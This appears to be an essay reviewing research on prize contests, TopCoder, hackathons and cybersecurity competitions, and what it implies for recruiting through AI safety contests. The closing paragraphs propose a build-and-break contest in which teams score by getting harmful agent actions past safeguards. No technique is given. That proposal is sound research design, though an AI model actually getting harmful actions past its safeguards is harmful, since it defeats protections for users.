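A contest organiser who hopes to attract outsiders needs to know whether outsiders have a realistic chance of winning. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied this on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash for solutions to scientific problems. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of these problems, in some cases after years of trying.

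The study covers 166 problems from 26 firms. The site eventually had about 80,000 registered users, of whom 14,659 opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted a solution, and 59 won. The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, or 30%.

Jeppesen and Lakhani then surveyed the 993 submitters and received 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. They asked people to rate how far the problem was from their expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the odds of winning by an estimated 3.3%. By that estimate, a person completely outside the field had about 21% better odds than a person inside it. In one case the paper retells, a physicist solved a chemical engineering problem with principles from electromagnetism.

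The result is encouraging but fragile. It was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11) when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. Winners were also about twice as likely as other submitters to answer the survey. And firms may have preferred unfamiliar solutions because they had already tried the familiar ones.

Jeppesen and Lakhani also looked at women, whom they treat as socially outside the scientific establishment. In their model, which adjusts for who chose to submit, women had a 23.4% higher probability of winning. Without that adjustment, 9 of the 113 women who submitted won (8%), compared with 50 of the 880 men (6%), a gap that chance alone would produce about a third of the time. Women were also less likely than men to submit anything after reading a problem, so an organiser who wants more women in a contest may gain more from encouraging them to submit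 than from changing the judging.

The outsiders on InnoCentive were experienced. About 65% of the people in the survey had a PhD, and nearly three-quarters of the winners built at least partly on earlier solutions, either their own or other people's. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their entries, compared with 33 for the others. This supports the idea that safety contests should try to attract specialists from neighbouring fields, such as decision theory, which two of the best entries to the AI Alignment Awards drew on. The survey provides little evidence about students who have just heard of alignment.

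Jeppesen and Lakhani also think a problem can't be solved through an open market without a clear statement of what counts as a solution. Many alignment problems lack such a statement.

Even a contest that outsiders win may not bring them into the field. On InnoCentive, firms and solvers stayed anonymous to each other, and winners handed over the rights to their solutions in exchange for the prize money. About 88% of winners won only once. Safety organisers who want to recruit people as well as collect solutions have to offer more than a prize, and the interviews and fellowships that some of them offer are a sensible way to do so.

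People who had read a problem were less likely to submit a solution when the award was larger, presumably because firms offered more for harder problems. Comparing turnout between contests with different prizes, such as Gray Swan's, can therefore give a misleading idea of how strongly prize money attracts people.

### What more rivals do to effort

The number of rivals affects how well entrants do. The best evidence comes from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. Its regular contests last 75 minutes, and a program scores the answers. TopCoder divides the hundreds of entrants into groups of up to 20. Every group gets the same problems, and people compete directly with the others in their group. Since 2004 TopCoder has assigned people to groups at random. Group sizes vary partly because some people who sign up don't appear.

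This is close to an experiment, because groups of different sizes attempt identical problems. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 cases in which a group attempted a problem, adjusting for the skill of the group's members. Nearly all groups had 15 to 20 people. The table gives the estimated change in points for each additional rival. The average score was about 283 points.

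| Problems | Average score in the group | Best score in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Drawing on one area of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Drawing on several areas | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Going from 15 to 20 competitors would therefore lower the average score by about 23 points, or 8%. Boudreau and colleagues think people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The drop was about as large in contests without a cash prize, so competitors probably cared about their rank as well as the money.

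Adding competitors can still raise the best score, because each one is another chance of an unusually good answer. The extra attempts outweigh the loss of effort when it is unclear which method will work, but not when the problem has a standard method. For most research problems in alignment, it is unclear which method will work, so an organiser who wants only the best solution has some reason to admit everyone.

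An organiser who wants to recruit people also has to care about the average entrant. How entrants respond to more rivals depends on their skill. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 contestants in 755 contests with random assignment. Most did worse as the number of rivals rose, but the most skilled did better. According to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of innovation policy, the least skilled hardly reacted. The performance of contestants in between, who could hope for a prize but not expect one, fell the most.

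Familiar rivals also affect competitors unevenly. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025), which covers 16,846 programmers and more than 4.6 million pairings between competitors, reports that programmers did better on average when chance placed them among established rivals. Skilled programmers benefited more, while less skilled ones did worse.

These results fit the complaints of people who gave up on the AI Alignment Prize after seeing how polished the winning entries were. But they support only limited conclusions. The outcome is a score after 75 minutes, and a contestant who is discouraged for an hour may return next week. The 2011 study also left out TopCoder's lower division, where newcomers start, so it provides no evidence about the people a safety organiser would most like to recruit. Finally, the effect of going from 15 rivals to 20 is a poor guide to what happens in a contest with 2,000.

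TopCoder's format may be more useful to safety organisers than its exact numbers. The company kept groups small partly because it thought competing against hundreds of people would intimidate entrants, and it separates newcomers from experts. A leaderboard challenge could do the same at almost no cost. It could also run an experiment on group size by randomly assigning entrants to large or small groups and checking a year later who was still working on safety.

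### A taste for competing

In another TopCoder experiment, cited in Innovation Growth Lab's summary as Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), elite programmers worked on one difficult problem for ten days in separate groups of 20. People who preferred a competitive format performed about twice as well as equally skilled people who had not chosen it. Sorting people by skill changed performance by only 5%.

If this holds for safety contests, an employer who recruits from the top of a leaderboard will get people who enjoy competing and miss some equally able researchers who ranked far lower or never entered. However, the participants were all elite programmers, so the 5% may understate how much skill would matter in a more mixed group.

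Cash also doubled performance in this experiment, a much larger effect than TopCoder's managers expected, since they had seen little difference between weekly contests with and without cash. The effect was probably larger because a prize can persuade people to work more hours over ten days, while in a 75-minute contest they can only concentrate harder. Safety contests that last weeks or months are more like the ten-day experiment, so Slepnev may have been too pessimistic about what money could do for the AI Alignment Prize. But extra effort over ten days is weak evidence that prizes lead people to change careers.

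### What happens to hackathon projects

Studies of what outlasts a hackathon mostly follow software, because code leaves a public record. In *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, Nolte and colleagues (2020) combined records from Devpost, where hackathon teams list their projects, with the projects' later activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. A considerable number of teams kept working on their projects after the event. Teams were more likely to continue in the short term if they had won or had prepared technically. Projects were more likely to last in the long term when the team had a mix of skills and intended to reach more users.

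Teams that worked intensively just after the event were less likely to continue in the long run, so early follow-up can be misleading. A safety hackathon team that spends the next two weeks improving its report may look like a success and then stop, perhaps because it has finished what it wanted to do.

*The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (Imam et al., 2021) traced the code in 22,183 projects from the same site. Teams had created only about 9% of it during the hackathon, and about a third of that new code later turned up in other projects. This much reuse suggests that even abandoned projects can produce something useful. But people can copy a file for trivial reasons, and they may reuse code without continuing the original idea.

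Neither study compared its teams with similar teams that never attended a hackathon, so they can't show what the events caused. They also followed projects rather than people. A participant might abandon a weekend project but still take a job in the field because the project taught them that they enjoyed research. Apart's hackathons mostly produce research reports, so the equivalent of code reuse would be citations or follow-up papers. An organiser could count those for every report, including those by teams that never got in touch again.

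### Security contests as recruitment

Cybersecurity has used contests to find talent for much longer than AI safety has. In the most common kind, called capture the flag, contestants break into practice systems or decode hidden data, and prove they succeeded by submitting a secret string of text. These contests are the nearest equivalent to red-teaming contests because they involve attacking systems and are scored automatically.

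Bashir and colleagues surveyed 588 participants in the contests at Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), a large student event (*Profiling cybersecurity competition participants*, 2017). Those who were more likely to go into security had more confidence in their own abilities, a more rational decision-making style and a stronger interest in investigative work. They probably had these traits before they entered. The results can help an organiser decide whom to invite, but they can't distinguish people whom the contest persuaded from those who already wanted a security career.

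A survey of intentions also doesn't measure which jobs people later take. Security has enough contests and student entrants to make a long follow-up study with a comparison group practical.

Employers in neighbouring fields pay attention to contest results. Boudreau and colleagues report that Google, Microsoft, Intel and Facebook sponsored TopCoder's contests and encouraged some applicants for programming jobs to get a rating there. Employers can learn more about an applicant from a rating built up over many contests than from one good result. But the rating mainly helps them choose among people who already want to be programmers, rather than increasing the number who do.

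*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 of the 95 entrants in a 24-hour university security contest that let them use an AI assistant. Seventeen of the 41 had never entered such a contest, and 22 had little or no knowledge of the subjects it covered, but most (31) were studying computer science or cybersecurity.

The results also suggest that entering a contest for the first time does not reliably show that someone is new to the subject. Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to two or fewer contests before, including four who had been to none, but seven of the eight had at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. A safety organiser who counted such first-time entrants as new talent would be mostly wrong.

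Tang and colleagues report that AI assistance let some people with little knowledge learn the missing concepts and solve problems they couldn't otherwise have attempted. Others repeated their prompts, hoping for a different answer. AI may therefore widen entry. However, the 41 people had volunteered for a study of AI use at a single event, and the proportions could be quite different elsewhere.

CSAW now has a contest in which entrants use language models to solve security problems. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the numbers of teams and participants grew substantially between 2023 and 2025 across North America, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. The contest has an in-class track, a standard track and a year-long expert track, which probably makes it easier for beginners to take part. But growth in numbers is weak evidence of growth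 in interest, because a student who enters through a class hasn't necessarily chosen security over anything else.

Xi and colleagues do have one good way to check what an entrant contributed. Teams must submit their conversations with the model or a record of the agent's actions, and a correct answer earns no score unless the record supports it. Organizers of an automatically scored safety contest could ask for the same records and learn much more about entrants than their rank.

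### Paying people to build as well as break

Most security contests, and the largest recent prizes in AI safety, reward breaking things. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests that tested an alternative in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in total. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks.

1. Teams build a program to a published specification. One contest asked for a cash machine and a bank server that could exchange messages without letting an eavesdropper read or change them.
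2. Teams get the source code of everyone's programs and look for flaws. They prove each flaw with a test that the organisers' software can run automatically.
3. Builders fix their programs. If one fix makes several failed tests pass, and the organisers agree that it corrects a single mistake, those tests count as one flaw.

There are separate prizes for the best builders and the best breakers. A builder earns 50 points for each required test that the program passes and up to 50 for each measure of performance. On a speed test, for example, the points are

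50 × (slowest time − own time) ÷ (slowest time − fastest time).

Each distinct flaw then costs the builder points, and the teams that found it share the same number of points between them.

| Flaw | Builder loses | Sole finder gains | Each of two finders gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Crash from unsafe use of memory | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Security flaw | 100 | 100 | 50 |

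Suppose a team's cash machine passes ten required tests, which earns 500 points. It takes 3 seconds on the speed test, where the fastest program takes 1 second and the slowest takes 9. That earns 50 × 6 ÷ 8 = 37.5 points, for a total of 537.5. Two rival teams then find that an eavesdropper can replay an old message and make the bank pay a deposit twice. A third rival finds an ordinary bug. The building team loses 125 points and finishes with 412.5. The first two rivals get 50 points each and the third gets 25.

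A fast but insecure program can therefore lose to a slower one that nobody can break. Breakers have a reason to look for flaws that others will miss, because an obvious flaw may be worth only a few points once ten teams have found it. Limiting the number of tests against each program also encourages them to examine many programs instead of repeatedly attacking the weakest one.

Teams could win prizes for building programs or for finding flaws in them, and 115 of the 141 teams that looked for flaws had also built a qualifying program. Those 115 teams found more security flaws than the teams that only looked for flaws. Parker and colleagues didn't assign teams to roles at random, so the difference may mean only that better teams managed to build one. But it is also consistent with the idea that building a defence teaches people how defences fail.

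The contest also took little work to judge. In the first contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 tests, and software rejected 15,314 of them. Builders dealt with 2,252 of the rest through 375 fixes. The organisers had to check each fix by hand, but most checks took a minute or two, or roughly 6 to 13 hours in total. One full-time organiser and two part-time judges ran the whole contest.

Parker and colleagues' study is much weaker evidence on recruitment. Most participants were finishing an online cybersecurity course, and they had about ten years of programming experience on average. When the researchers also opened a contest to students outside the course, so few entered that the researchers merged it with the course's own contest. They did not track participants' later careers.

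Repairing things was also less popular than building or breaking them. Some teams with no chance of a prize skipped the last phase, and offering prizes that rose with a team's final score didn't help. The organisers also had to adjust the scoring. In an earlier trial, a security flaw was worth only twice as much as an ordinary bug, and the results were better when it was worth four times as much.

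A version for AI safety could ask teams to build safeguards for the same AI agent. Builders would earn points for each ordinary task the protected agent completed, so that nobody could win by making it refuse everything. Breakers would earn points for each harmful action they got past a safeguard. Amazon's contest had both attackers and defenders, but gave each university team only one role. In this version, the same people could try both, and someone who entered for the attack prizes might become interested in defence.

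The hardest part to copy is the rule that each fix counts as one flaw. A programmer can change three lines of a bank server and see which tests now pass, but someone who retrains a model to resist one attack may also stop twenty unrelated attacks, or make the model worse at something else, without knowing why. The scoring would work best for safeguards made partly of ordinary software, such as limits on which files an agent may open. For changes to the model, the organisers could skip the repair phase and test each safeguard against a hidden set of attacks that breakers had found in an earlier round.
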